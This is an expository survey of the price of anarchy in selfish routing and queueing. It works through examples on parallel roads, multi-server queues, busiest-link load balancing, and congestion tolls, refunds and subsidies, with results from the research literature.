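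When demand is just above 3, selfish users put 2 on the first path and slightly more than 1 on the second, so the second path's cost steps up from 1 to 2. Everyone then has a cost of 2, and the total is about 6. A planner keeps the second path at exactly 1, where it still costs 1, and sends the rest along the first. The total is then about 1 + 4 = 5, and the ratio is 6/5. Because the steps double, the same ratio recurs just above demands of 6, 12, 24 and so on, and also just above 1.5, 0.75 and every further halving. If each step multiplies the cost by a instead of 2, the recurring ratio is (4 + 4a)/(4 + 3a), which tends to 4/3 as a grows.

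The problem can arise without sudden jumps, since a continuous cost can follow the steps closely. It can also arise with convex costs, though the loss may be tiny. If one path costs x² and the other follows straight lines between the points of that curve at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a loss of about 0.6% recurs at every doubling of demand. The 2016 paper also proves that for some pairs of costs the ratio has no upper limit as demand grows.

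In all these two-path examples with steps, the ratio returns to 1 between peaks. The 2017 paper gives a three-path network in which the ratio stays above 1 at every demand. The costs are x^d·[1 + ½·sin(log x)], x^d and x^d·[1 + ½·cos(log x)], which are smooth and, for d of 2 or more, strictly convex. All three grow at the same overall rate, but the waves in the first and third repeat at every scale. These examples show that the theorem needs its conditions. They give little reason to worry about roads, because a road's travel time would have to repeat the same pattern from a handful of cars up to arbitrarily many millions.

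### Large users

The results so far assume negligibly small users. In *On the Inefficiency of Atomic Splittable Routing Games over Parallel Links*, Brun and Doncel consider a fixed number n of large users, who can each split their traffic over all the paths. A path carrying traffic x has cost c_1·φ(x) or c_2·φ(x), depending on its type, where c_1 < c_2 and φ is a rising function that equals 1 on an empty path. For a given total demand, the worst case is n users of equal size, a result they take from earlier work by Brun and Prabhu.

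Let y be the traffic on each cheap path. The planner opens the expensive paths when

φ(y) + y·φ′(y) = c_2/c_1

and n equal users open them when

φ(y) + (1/n)·y·φ′(y) = c_2/c_1

The second condition differs because each user bears only 1/n of the delay that extra traffic causes. When users are negligibly small, the 1/n term vanishes.

Brun and Doncel proved, for exponential costs and for φ(x) = (1 + x)^m with m ≥ 2, that the ratio is 1 until the planner starts using the expensive paths, rises until the users start using them too, and then falls. The ratio therefore peaks at that second point, as it does with affine costs and small users. In one example with φ(x) = e^x, five users share one cheap path (c_1 = 1) and nine expensive ones (c_2 = 10). The planner starts using the expensive paths at a demand of 1.42 and the users at 1.97, where the ratio peaks at 1.21. Negligibly small users would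 not start using them until a demand of 2.30, where the ratio would be about 1.49, so having a few large users instead of many small ones removes more than half of the peak loss.

The peak depends only on the cost ratio c_1/c_2 and the number of cheap paths per expensive one. It is highest when one path is cheap and the rest are expensive, so adding expensive paths raises it, just as the extra copies of the third road did above. The theorem covers only two types of path. For four paths with cost factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, Brun and Doncel computed the curve numerically and found a peak at each opening, but they could not prove which peak is the highest.

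### Estimates for real cities

The ratio follows a similar course as traffic grows in city road networks, which are far from parallel. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed it for a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which has 528 pairs of origins and destinations and travel times that typically rise with the fourth power of traffic. They limited each pair to its five shortest routes and scaled all trips by the same factor. The ratio is 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rises and eventually declines. At the network's median load of about 360,000 trips per hour, it is 1.005.

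That half a percent is the gap between two computed flows, so it tests the theory on a realistic map but doesn't show how drivers behave. Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008) found a curve of the same shape for Boston, London and New York, where the ratio starts at 1, fluctuates at intermediate traffic and returns to 1 when traffic is heavy. O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016) found the same three phases in three cities and traced the fluctuations to routes coming into and out of use.

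Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) analysed the trips of thousands of students in Singapore. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues (2017) report that the study estimated an upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy, so the true loss is probably smaller. Even the bound is far below 2.15, the maximum for travel times that rise with the fourth power of traffic. The data also suggest that Singapore's roads are often only lightly congested, and theory predicts a small loss in light traffic. The estimate is good evidence that one well-run city at its usual load is far from the worst case, but weaker evidence about cities where rush-hour traffic is near a level at which the loss peaks.

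### Drivers who choose only roughly

Observed traffic is never in exact equilibrium, because drivers misjudge travel times or stick to a familiar road. Cheng and Jiang model drivers who accept any route that takes up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. They show that on parallel paths, total travel time then stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε times the equilibrium total, as long as the travel time on each path never falls as its traffic grows. They credit the upper limit to Kleer and Schäfer (2017).

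For parallel paths, let L be the cost to each user at equilibrium, and let the tolerant drivers settle on another flow with the same demand.

1. At least one path that was in use at equilibrium now carries no more traffic than before, since otherwise the total would exceed the demand. That path costs at most L, so no driver accepts a path costing more than (1 + ε)·L.
2. At least one path now in use carries no less traffic than at equilibrium, and it costs at least L. Drivers accept it, so the fastest path must cost at least L/(1 + ε).

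Every driver's travel time therefore lies between L/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)·L. If two roads have constant travel times of 1 and 1 + ε and everyone takes the slower one, each driver's travel time reaches the upper limit, but congestion plays no part in the loss.

In the three-road network at a demand of 3, a tolerance of 5% keeps the total travel time between 5.71 and 6.30, compared with 6 at equilibrium. The lowest total that tolerant drivers can actually reach is about 5.91, less than a fifth of the way from equilibrium to the optimum of 5.5. To reach the optimum, some drivers would have to accept a road with a travel time of 2.5 when another has a travel time of 1.5, which is a tolerance of 67%.

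A city's total travel time is a less reliable guide to its equilibrium. With fourth-power costs and no restriction on how routes overlap, Cheng and Jiang's limits allow the total to be as much as 30% below the equilibrium total when the tolerance is 5%. Observed traffic could therefore be close to the optimum in a city where strictly selfish drivers would lose much more time.

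## Queues and the slowest user: losses that grow with the number of paths

On roads, the maximum loss is determined by how travel time varies with traffic, and two paths are often enough to reach it. In queues, the maximum grows with the number of paths, and selfish users choosing among K servers can cause up to K times as much delay as a planner would. The number of paths can also matter when delay depends on traffic in a very simple way, if the loss is measured by the slowest user's delay instead of the total.

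### A path that can fill up

Suppose that each path leads to one server, whose capacity μ is the average number of users it can serve per unit of time. Users arrive at random (as a Poisson process), the time each one needs also varies at random (with an exponential distribution), and nobody sees the queues before choosing. When traffic x goes to a server, the mean time from arrival to the end of service is

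1/(μ − x)

The delay depends only on the spare capacity, μ − x. If a server can handle 10 users a minute, the delay is 6 seconds when it is almost idle, 12 seconds when 5 users arrive a minute, one minute when 9 arrive, and ten minutes at an arrival rate of 9.9.

The total cost on a server is x/(μ − x), which is also the average number of users waiting or in service there. The marginal cost is μ/(μ − x)². On a road with an affine cost, the marginal cost is at most twice the cost per user. On a server it is μ/(μ − x) times the cost per user, which in the example is 10 times at a traffic of 9 and 100 times at 9.9, so selfish users near capacity ignore almost all of the delay they cause.

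### Which servers come into use

*The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server* (Haviv and Roughgarden, 2006) compares the two outcomes for any set of capacities. The K servers are numbered from fastest to slowest. M_j is the total capacity of the first j servers, and Q_j is the sum of the square roots of their capacities. The demand r is below the total capacity of all K servers.

At equilibrium, all used servers have the same delay and therefore the same spare capacity, s. With j servers in use, s = (M_j − r)/j, each user's delay is 1/s, and

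equilibrium total = j·r/(M_j − r)

A server stays empty while its capacity is at most s, because even when empty it would be no faster than the servers in use. Selfish users start using server j when demand reaches M_{j−1} − (j − 1)·μ_j.

A planner equalises marginal costs instead, which means giving each used server spare capacity in proportion to √μ. The result is

optimal total = Q_j²/(M_j − r) − j

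and the planner opens server j at a demand of M_{j−1} − √μ_j·Q_{j−1}. This is never later than selfish users do, so the optimum uses at least as many servers as the equilibrium.

With two servers of capacities 9 and 1, the planner starts using the slower one when demand reaches 6, but selfish users don't until it reaches 8. At a demand of 8, the total delay is 8 in equilibrium and 16/2 − 2 = 6 at the optimum, a ratio of 4/3. If the servers were identical, the planner and selfish users would both divide the traffic equally, and the ratio would be 1 at every demand.

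Unlike on ordinary roads, heavy traffic does not eliminate the loss in queues. Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues (2014) show in *Is Price of Anarchy the Right Measure for Load-Balancing Games?* that as demand approaches total capacity, the ratio for negligibly small users tends to K·M_K/Q_K². For capacities of 9 and 1, that is 20/16, or 1.25. Total delay grows without limit under both selfish and planned routing, but the ratio stays above 1 because selfish users split the remaining spare capacity equally between the servers, while the planner leaves three quarters of it on the fast one.

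### Why the ratio cannot exceed the number of servers

Haviv and Roughgarden's proof begins with the case in which both outcomes use the same j servers. M and Q refer to those servers.

1. **Divide the totals.** The ratio of equilibrium to optimum is j·r/[Q² − j·(M − r)].

2. **Find the worst demand.** This ratio falls as r rises, so it is highest at the lowest demand for which selfish users need all j servers, which is r = M − j·μ_j.

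3. **Find the worst capacities.** Fix the total capacity and the capacity of the slowest server. The ratio is then highest when Q is smallest, and Q is smallest when one server is fast and the other j − 1 are equally slow. Substituting these capacities gives a ratio of at most j.

4. **Allow for servers that only the planner uses.** Raise the capacity of each such server to s, the spare capacity on the servers in use at equilibrium. Selfish users still have no reason to switch, so the equilibrium total stays the same, while the optimal total falls. The change can therefore only raise the ratio. A sliver of extra demand would now bring all these servers into use at equilibrium, so the first three steps apply to them.

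The price of anarchy is therefore at most the number of servers that the optimum uses, and so at most K.

Wu and Starobinski, in *On the Price of Anarchy in Unbounded Delay Networks*, found the same ceiling and have a quicker way through the second and third steps. Every server in use at equilibrium has a capacity above s, so for any two of them √(μ_i·μ_h) is also above s. Expanding Q² gives M plus j(j − 1) products of this kind. For two or more servers, therefore,

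Q² > M + j(j − 1)·s = r + j²·s

where the last step uses M = r + j·s. Since j·(M − r) equals j²·s, this inequality is the same as the claim that the ratio is below j.

### One fast server and two slow ones

An example from Haviv and Roughgarden shows that the ceiling cannot be lowered. Suppose 1,000 users arrive per unit of time at three servers with capacities 1001.1, 1.1 and 1.1. If everyone uses the fast server, its spare capacity is 1.1, so each user's delay is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An empty slow server has the same delay, so nobody gains by switching. The average number of users in the system is then 1,000/1.1, or about 909.

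Now move one unit of traffic to each slow server. The fast server has 998 units left and a spare capacity of 3.1, so it holds 998/3.1, or about 322 users. Each slow server has a spare capacity of 0.1 and holds 10. The total is about 342, and the ratio is 2.66. (The exact optimum moves 0.997 units to each slow server, which lowers the total by less than 0.02.)

Almost everyone's delay falls from 0.91 to 0.32, but two users in every thousand have a delay of 10, about eleven times their previous delay. Any mechanism designed to reach this optimum has to find those users and give them a reason to stay on their path.

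The ratio approaches 3 only if the fast server is enormously faster than the others. With a demand of one million and capacities of 1,000,001.01, 1.01 and 1.01, moving one unit to each slow server gives 2.98. Doncel and colleagues' formulas show how the loss depends on both speed and numbers. If one server is b times as fast as each of the other K − 1, the highest ratio at any demand is

K·(√b + 1)/(2K + √b − 1)

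| Speed of the fast server relative to a slow one | 2 servers | 3 servers | 10 servers | 100 servers | Limit for many servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.69 | 2.20 | 3.79 | 5.26 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 2.89 | 8.49 | 33.8 | 50.5 |

A data centre whose machines differ in speed by a factor of 4 therefore cannot lose a factor of 100, even if it has 100 machines.

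A simple central rule may do no better than selfish choice. In *A Comparative Analysis of Server Selection in Content Replication Networks*, Wu and Starobinski study systems that keep copies of the same web pages on several servers. Some try to equalise delays, which reproduces the selfish equilibrium. Others give every server the same percentage load. Equalising loads never gives a lower average delay than equalising delays, and at low demand it can give one nearly K times as high, because it sends users to slow servers while a fast one is almost idle. For both rules, the worst-case ratio of average delay to the optimum is K.

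The ceiling of K also depends on how service times vary. For general service times near capacity, Wu and Starobinski give each server a factor (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of its service time divided by the mean. The factor is 1 for exponential times and 1/2 for constant ones. The worst ratio is at least the sum of these factors divided by the fastest server's factor. With one fast server that has constant service times and two slow servers that have exponential ones, this lower bound is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/0.5 = 5. They conjecture that the lower bound is also the ceiling.

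### Guaranteed spare capacity

Roughgarden's result that a network's layout does not affect the ceiling is of little help for queues in general, since their anarchy value is infinite. It becomes useful when some capacity is certain to stay spare. If total demand is at most R and every server has a capacity of at least u, where u is above R, Roughgarden shows that

price of anarchy = ½·[1 + √(u/(u − R))]

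for networks of any shape. This is 1.21 if R is half of u, 2.08 if it is 90% and 5.5 if it is 99%. The number of paths has dropped out, but the condition is severe, as even the slowest server must be able to carry the whole demand alone.

Lecture slides by Roughgarden (2009) give a version with a milder condition. If a fraction f of every link's capacity stays unused, selfish delay is at most ½·(1 + 1/√f) times the optimum. The slides call 10% spare capacity sufficient for "near-optimal routing", although the bound still allows delay up to 2.08 times the optimum in that case.

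This bound and the number of servers are both valid bounds, and the lower one is more useful. In the three-server example, the fast server has only 0.11% of its capacity spare at equilibrium, so the spare-capacity bound is 15.6, much worse than the number of servers, 3. With 100 slow servers, the spare-capacity bound is the lower one. The last column of the table above is the spare-capacity bound for each row.

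Doubling every capacity also reduces selfish delay at least as much as optimal routing would, as Roughgarden points out from his work with Tardos. In the three-server example, doubling is far more effective than optimal routing. It gives the fast server a spare capacity of about 1,002 and cuts the average number of users in the system from 909 to just under 1.

### A few large dispatchers

In many server farms, several dispatchers choose servers on the users' behalf. Each dispatcher receives a stream of jobs and divides it among the servers to minimise the delay of its own jobs. *Price of Anarchy in Non-Cooperative Load Balancing Games* (Ayesta, Brun and Prabhu, 2011) studies n such dispatchers and gives each server its own holding cost, charged per job per unit of time. For a given total demand, the worst case is again when all dispatchers have equal shares.

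Ayesta and colleagues proved that, for any number of servers from two upwards,

n/(2√n − 1) ≤ price of anarchy ≤ √n

The price of anarchy is between 1.09 and 1.41 for two dispatchers, and between 5.3 and 10 for a hundred. The upper limit for n dispatchers is √n, which comes from comparing the selfish and optimal outcomes server by server. Dispatchers use only servers that the planner also uses, and the average number of jobs on each of those is at most √n times its optimal value.

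Two servers are enough to show the lower bound. Server A has a very low holding cost and a capacity that exceeds total demand by a tiny amount δ. Server B has a capacity and a holding cost of 1. A's holding cost is just low enough that no dispatcher uses B. Each dispatcher counts only its own nth of the delay that extra traffic causes on A, so the total cost at equilibrium is about n·δ. A planner would move a little traffic to B, raising the spare capacity on A from δ to √n·δ. The cost on A then falls to √n·δ and the cost on B is about (√n − 1)·δ, for a total of about (2√n − 1)·δ.

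With equal holding costs, the price of anarchy again depends on the number of servers, but the number of dispatchers limits how high it can rise. For n dispatchers and K servers of two speeds, Doncel and colleagues proved that it is at most K and at most n/(2√n − 1). It rises with K and approaches the second limit as K grows. With two dispatchers, the loss is therefore at most 9.4%, however many servers there are. With three servers, K is the lower of the two limits only when there are at least 30 dispatchers.

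Doncel and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy is too pessimistic, because the ratio is close to 1 for most sets of servers. That is fair when there are only a few dispatchers. For 100 servers of capacity 100 and 300 of capacity 10, their formula gives a ratio at the worst demand of 1.03 with two dispatchers and 1.14 with five. With negligibly small users, however, the ratio is 1.64, which is small only compared with the ceiling of 400.

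### The busiest link

The total delay can be low even when a few users are very slow, such as the two in a thousand above. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, each user places a load on a single link, and the delay on a link is its total load divided by its capacity. The model measures an outcome by the largest delay on any link. Selfish routing causes no loss by this measure when each user's load is negligibly small, so any loss comes from the size of the individual loads.

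Suppose first that the K links are identical and nobody chooses at random (a "pure" equilibrium). Epstein and van Stee (2009), in *The price of anarchy on uniformly related machines revisited*, derive the exact price of anarchy from earlier scheduling research:

2K/(K + 1) = 2 − 2/(K + 1)

A short argument gives the upper limit. Let L be the load on the busiest link at equilibrium. If that link carries a single user, no planner can do better. Otherwise its smallest user has a load of at most L/2. That user does not gain by moving, so every other link carries at least L/2. The total load is therefore at least L + (K − 1)·L/2 = (K + 1)·L/2, and even an equal division would put at least (K + 1)·L/(2K) on each link.

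For three links the formula gives 3/2, and eight users are enough to reach it. Two have a load of 3 and six have a load of 1. If both large users share one link and three small users share each of the others, the links carry 6, 3 and 3. A large user who moved would still face a load of 6, so nobody gains by moving. The optimum puts one large and one small user on each of two links and four small users on the third, so every link carries 4 and the ratio is 6/4.

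Random choice makes the loss larger. Let K users, each with a load of 1, pick one of K identical links at random. At the optimum, each link has one user, so the busiest link carries 1. For three links there are 27 equally likely outcomes. The busiest link carries 3 in three of them, 2 in eighteen and 1 in six, so its expected load is 17/9, or about 1.89. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou observed that this expected load grows in proportion to log K/log log K, and others later proved that no random ("mixed") equilibrium on identical links is worse by more than a constant factor. The ratio log K/log log K grows very slowly, from 3.6 for a thousand links to 5.3 for a million.

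When links are unequal, the price of anarchy is no longer capped at 2, even without random choice. For example, suppose three links have capacities 2, 1 and 1, and three users have loads 2, 1 and 1. At the optimum, each user has a link that matches their load, and every delay is 1. There is also an equilibrium in which the large user is on a slow link, with a delay of 2, and both small users are on the fast link, with a delay of 1. The large user would still have a delay of 2 on either of the other links, and a small user would still have a delay of 1 on the empty link. The ratio here is 2, which is the exact price of anarchy for three unequal links. For two unequal links, it is the golden ratio, about 1.62.

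For larger K, the price for pure equilibria on unequal links also grows in proportion to log K/log log K. Epstein and van Stee traced this growth to the number of different link speeds. With at most p speeds, where p is at least 2, the price is exactly p + 1 however many links there are. The price is therefore at most 3 for one fast link beside any number of identical slow ones, whereas it can be K for queues in the same arrangement.

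### Users who may use only some links

The losses grow further if each user may choose from only some of the links. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, in *The Price of Anarchy for Restricted Parallel Links*, build a bad equilibrium from layers of identical links and users with a load of 1. A small version has eleven links and eleven users:

- One link carries three users, who could each move to either of two other links.
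- Those two links carry two users each, who could move to any of four further links.
- Those four links carry one user each, who could move to any of the last four links, which are empty.

A user who moved one layer down would face the same delay, so nobody moves. The planner shifts users down the layers until every link carries one user, which gives a ratio of 3. The same construction needs 49 links for a ratio of 4.

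If the links are also unequal, the loss can grow almost as fast as the number of links. Suppose four links have capacities 6, 6, 3 and 1. Three users have loads 6, 6 and 3, and each may use either the link in the same position in the list or the next one. If each takes the next one, the delays are 1, 2 and 3. The last user would also have a delay of 3 on the third link, which already carries a load of 6, and the other two users can't reduce their delays by switching either. If each user took the first of their two links instead, every delay would be 1. Gairing and colleagues extend this example to any number of links K and prove that the price of anarchy lies between K − 1 and K.

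| Links | Choice | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | All links | 2 − 2/(K + 1) | order of log K/log log K |
| Unequal | All links | order of log K/log log K | order of log K/log log log K |
| Identical | Some links | order of log K/log log K | order of log K/log log log K |
| Unequal | Some links | at least K − 1, below K | not given |

### How the number of paths enters

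In queues with small users, the number of paths matters because a slow server can take only a limited amount of traffic, unlike Pigou's wide road, which could take everyone without slowing down. A server that selfish users leave empty has a capacity of at most s, the spare capacity on each server they do use. If they use only one of K servers, the planner can move traffic to the other K − 1 and raise its spare capacity from s to at most K·s. Near capacity, where delay is the inverse of spare capacity, this can cut the delay by a factor of almost K. With large dispatchers and unequal holding costs, the server with the lower holding cost can be so sensitive to load that moving a tiny amount of traffic off it is enough. One other server can take that traffic, so the loss depends on the number of dispatchers and not on the number of additional servers.

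The loss measured on the busiest link depends on the number of links, K, in a different way in each case. When links are identical and users don't choose at random, each extra link can be half as loaded as the busiest one, which lowers the average load a planner could achieve. When users choose at random, having more links and users makes it more likely that too many users choose the same link. When links are unequal, K matters only because more links allow more different speeds. When users can choose only certain links, a larger K allows a longer chain in which each group of users blocks the one before.

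## Tolls and refunds on congested paths

A toll can make selfish users account for the delay they cause to others on their path. It also takes money from them, so it can eliminate the inefficiency of selfish routing and still leave every user worse off.

### Marginal-cost tolls

The marginal-cost toll on a path equals that delay, x·c′(x), evaluated at the optimal flow. If all users count a unit of toll the same as a unit of travel cost, these tolls turn the optimum into an equilibrium:

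1. At the optimal flow, the toll and the travel cost on a path add up to its marginal cost.
2. At an optimum, all used paths have the same marginal cost and no unused path has a lower one.
3. Every user therefore already has the lowest available sum of travel cost and toll, and nobody gains by switching.

The argument also applies to networks of any shape. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden call the result classical in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (2005).

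The three roads from earlier have costs x, 1 + x and 2 + x, with a total demand of 3. Every cost has a slope of 1, so the marginal-cost toll on each road equals its optimal flow, which gives tolls of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The travel costs are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so each user bears a total cost of 3 on any road, compared with 2 without tolls.

Only the differences between tolls affect which road people choose. Tolls of 1, 0.5 and 0 therefore produce the same flow as any other tolls with the same differences, and each user's travel time and toll add up to 2.5.

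| Scheme | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Money collected | Total travel cost | Borne by each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Smaller tolls | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced payments | 1/3 | −1/6 | −2/3 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.83 |

### Who keeps the money

Both toll schemes cut total travel cost from 6 to 5.5, but if the authority keeps the money, every user is worse off than without tolls. No other set of tolls would help them, because at least one road in use must still have a travel cost of 2 or more, as with the tolerant drivers earlier, and in equilibrium everyone bears the same sum of travel cost and toll.

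If the smaller tolls are refunded equally, however, every user gains 1/6 compared with the untolled equilibrium. The tolls raise 2, which is enough to give each user 2/3 back whichever road they take. Users of road 1 then pay a net 1/3, while users of road 2 receive a net 1/6 and users of road 3 receive 2/3. Travel time plus net payment is 5.5/3, or about 1.83, for every user. The budget balances, and the participation condition holds because every user gains. Refunding the larger tolls equally gives the same result.

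Cole and colleagues studied charges that cannot be refunded, either because returning the money is impractical or because the charge is itself a delay. They proved that in any network with affine costs, marginal-cost tolls never lower users' burden, meaning delay plus toll. By the halving rule, tolled users at half the demand bear exactly what untolled users bear at full demand, and doubling the tolled demand cannot reduce that burden. On the three roads, a tolled demand of 1.5 splits into flows of 1, 0.5 and 0, and each user bears 2, the same as untolled users at a demand of 3. With tolls at a demand of 3, each user bears 3.

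Tolls other than marginal-cost tolls can help users when paths share roads. In the standard example of Braess's paradox, a toll of 1/2 on the shortcut lowers everyone's cost from 2 to 3/2. All users avoid the shortcut, so nobody pays the toll. Marginal-cost tolls produce the same traffic in that network, but everyone pays 1/2, so each user's total cost, including the toll, is still 2. Cole and colleagues proved that when costs are affine, unrefunded tolls can't lower users' total costs any more than closing roads can.

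### Unknown demand

Christodoulou and colleagues point out that earlier work on tolls assumed that the authority knows the demand. A toll that varies with the traffic on its own road can avoid this assumption. If a road with cost ax + b always charges ax, its users bear its marginal cost at every level of traffic, and the resulting flow is optimal at every demand. But such tolls can charge users without improving the flow. On Pigou's roads with a demand of 1/2, everyone takes the narrow road even without a toll, which is already optimal, so the toll only raises each user's total cost from 1/2 to 1.

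Fixed tolls can also produce the optimal flow at every demand. Tolls of 1, 0.5 and 0 do this on the three affine roads because the optimal flow always puts 0.5 more traffic on each road than on the next one, as long as both are in use. Fixed tolls can fail when the roads' costs grow with different powers of traffic. For two roads costing x and x² and a demand of 2, the marginal-cost tolls are about 1.13 and 1.51. If the authority keeps these tolls when demand falls to 0.2, everyone takes the first road, and total travel cost is almost seven times what it would be without tolls.

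### Users who value time differently

Users value their time differently. A user who values a unit of time at v bears a cost of v·c(x) plus the toll. Suppose that half the users of the three roads have v = 2 and the other half have v = 1/2. Without tolls, every trip takes 2 units of time, which costs each user in the first group 4 and each user in the second group 1.

The tolls of 1, 0.5 and 0 no longer produce the optimum. Road 2 is faster than road 3, but users with v = 1/2 are less willing to pay for the time saved, so too many of them take road 3. The flows on roads 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and total travel time is 5.625 instead of the optimal 5.5.

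An authority that knows the two values can correct this with tolls of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 on roads 1, 2 and 3. The users with v = 2 then all take road 1, the others divide between roads 2 and 3, and total travel time is 5.5. Before any refund, the combined cost of time and toll is 3.75 for each user in the first group, 0.25 less than without tolls, and 1.25 for each user in the second group, 0.25 more. Opponents of road pricing are referring to this pattern when they say that tolls favour the rich.

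### Refunds that leave no group worse off

On parallel paths, refunding the toll revenue equally to all users leaves no one worse off than without tolls. The tolls above raise 1.375, or 0.458 per user. With the tolls and refund, each user's total cost is 3.29 instead of 4 for those with v = 2, and 0.79 instead of 1 for those with v = 1/2.

If tolls lower total travel time and every user can take every path, refunding the revenue equally leaves every user better off, whatever their values of time. Suppose a user picked a path at random, with probabilities proportional to the traffic. Their expected travel time would be the average for all users, which is lower than before, and their expected toll would equal the refund. They would therefore gain on average, and the path they actually choose is at least as good for them. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *When Efficiency meets Equity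 in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, credit earlier work with the general result for users who share one origin and one destination. Xiao, Tang and Zhang, in *Credit-based Pricing for Multi-user Class Transportation Facilities*, similarly found that with a single origin or a single destination, some set of charges, which may be positive or negative, is optimal, balances the budget and harms nobody.

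Users who travel between different places need different refunds. Guo and Yang found a formula for them in 2010, and Jalota and colleagues build on it. Each member of a group receives

refund = (what they bear with tolls) − (what they bore without tolls) + (a share of the saving)

The first two terms undo the effect of the tolls on that group. The saving is the fall in total travel time, weighted by each user's value of time. The authority may divide it among the groups as it likes. The refunds always add up to the toll revenue, and nobody loses as long as the saving isn't negative.

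On the three roads the weighted total falls from 7.5 to 6.125, a saving of 1.375. If the authority divides this saving equally, each user ends up 0.458 better off, with a refund of 0.208 for users with v = 2 and 0.708 for users with v = 1/2. But the authority has to know which group each user belongs to, which it would not need to know if it gave everyone the same refund. If it relies on what users declare, the scheme is not incentive compatible, because a user with v = 2 could gain 0.5 by posing as a user with v = 1/2.

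Jalota and colleagues assume that the authority knows each group's income, value of time, origin and destination, and they describe their results as theoretical limits. Under these assumptions, refunds can also reverse the effect of tolls on inequality. They cite a theorem that any toll without a refund makes incomes more unequal when users share one origin and destination and their values of time are proportional to income. With the refund above and the saving shared equally, incomes are no more unequal after the trip than before it.

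Another condition is that the number of trips stays fixed. Balanced payments on the three roads lower the cost of a trip from 2 to 1.83, which in practice would attract more traffic. Guo and Yang (2014), in *Pareto-Improving Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding with Elastic Demand*, extended their analysis to demand that responds to cost.

### Unknown sensitivity to money

Often the authority does not know how users weigh money against time. Let s be a user's sensitivity to money, which is the inverse of their value of time, and let each road charge κ·ax, a multiple κ of the toll that varies with traffic. If all users of the three roads have the same s, total travel cost at a demand of 3 is

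6 − 2κs/(1 + κs)²

The total is lowest, at 5.5, when κs = 1. A toll a quarter of that size or four times that size gives 5.68. With a very large toll the total returns to 6, because users then care only about the toll and spread equally over the three roads, which puts too many on the slowest.

Since errors by the same factor in either direction do equal harm, the safest toll lies midway between the extremes in ratio terms. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, proved this for any number of parallel affine paths. If sensitivities lie between S_L and S_U, the best multiple is κ = 1/√(S_L·S_U), and with q = S_L/S_U,

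price of anarchy = (4/3)·[1 − √q/(1 + √q)²]

The price of anarchy is 1.04 if the most sensitive users are four times as sensitive to tolls as the least sensitive, 1.09 if they are 10 times as sensitive, and 1.22 if they are 100 times as sensitive. A population with mixed sensitivities does no worse than one in which all users have the same extreme sensitivity.

Brown and Marden's theorem requires every path to be in use before tolls are introduced. Otherwise, tolls on the good paths could push users who are very sensitive to tolls onto a path so slow that nobody should take it. To prevent this, Brown and Marden propose a toll on the slow path high enough to effectively close it.

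### Subsidies compared with tolls

An authority can also reach the optimum by paying users. On the three roads, it can pay each user half the cost of their road when empty, which is 0 on road 1, 0.5 on road 2 and 1 on road 3. Users then face costs of x, 0.5 + x and 1 + x. These are half the marginal costs, so users rank the roads as they would under marginal-cost tolls. Each user bears a net cost of 1.5, and the authority spends 1 in total.

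Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, proved that subsidies can reduce the price of anarchy at least as much as tolls when all users respond alike and the same limit applies to both. If the payment on a road cannot exceed a quarter of its travel cost, and the authority sets each payment without knowing the rest of the network, the price of anarchy for affine costs is 1.16 with the best tolls and 1.125 with the best subsidies. When the limit is half the travel cost, the price of anarchy falls to 1.07 with tolls and 1 with subsidies.

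Tolls are safer than refunds when sensitivity is unknown. The table gives the total travel cost on the three roads when everyone has sensitivity s but the authority assumes that s = 1. Without tolls or refunds, the total is 6.

| Actual sensitivity s | Toll equal to ax | Subsidy equal to b/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.68 | 5.78 |
| 1/2 | 5.56 | 5.63 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 5.56 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 5.68 | 10.00 |

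At s = 2, the subsidy offsets the whole difference in travel time between the empty roads, so users spread out equally and the subsidy brings no improvement. At s = 4, users value the money more than the time they lose, and two thirds of them crowd onto the slowest road. The toll doesn't cause this crowding because it rises with the traffic on each road.

Ferguson and colleagues give an example with two groups of users whose sensitivities are 2 and 1/2. In their network, the ratio to the optimum is 1.47 with no scheme, 1.32 with a subsidy and 1.04 with a toll. Either scheme would bring it to 1 if all users had a sensitivity of 1. They also prove that tolls without an upper limit can bring the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 1, even if the authority does not know the sensitivities. No subsidy rule that depends only on each road's own travel time can do the same.

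The tolls in that result can be very high. If each of the three roads charges ten times its marginal cost, users choose between them almost entirely by marginal cost, and for sensitivities between 1/2 and 2 the total travel cost is at most 5.504. But each user pays about 30 in tolls for a trip with a travel cost of around 2. Unless the authority refunded nearly all of the toll, most people would not travel.

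### Priced lanes beside free ones

Some American highways have toll lanes beside free lanes, which is close to the parallel-path model. On I-394 in Minneapolis, the toll depends on the density of traffic and can change every three minutes. *The Distribution of Value of Time* (Mattia, 2023) used these changes to estimate how much drivers pay for the time they save. Drivers in the toll lane pay about $67 per hour saved. Among all drivers, the estimated value of an hour is $17 at the median, $35 at the 75th percentile and $166 at the 95th.

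The 95th-percentile value is 9.5 times the median. If sensitivities varied by only that factor, Brown and Marden's bound would be about 1.09, so a toll scheme can still work with uncertainty on this scale. However, pricing a lane does not always improve welfare. In Mattia's model of when people commute and which lane they use, turning the express lane into an ordinary lane raises welfare per driver.

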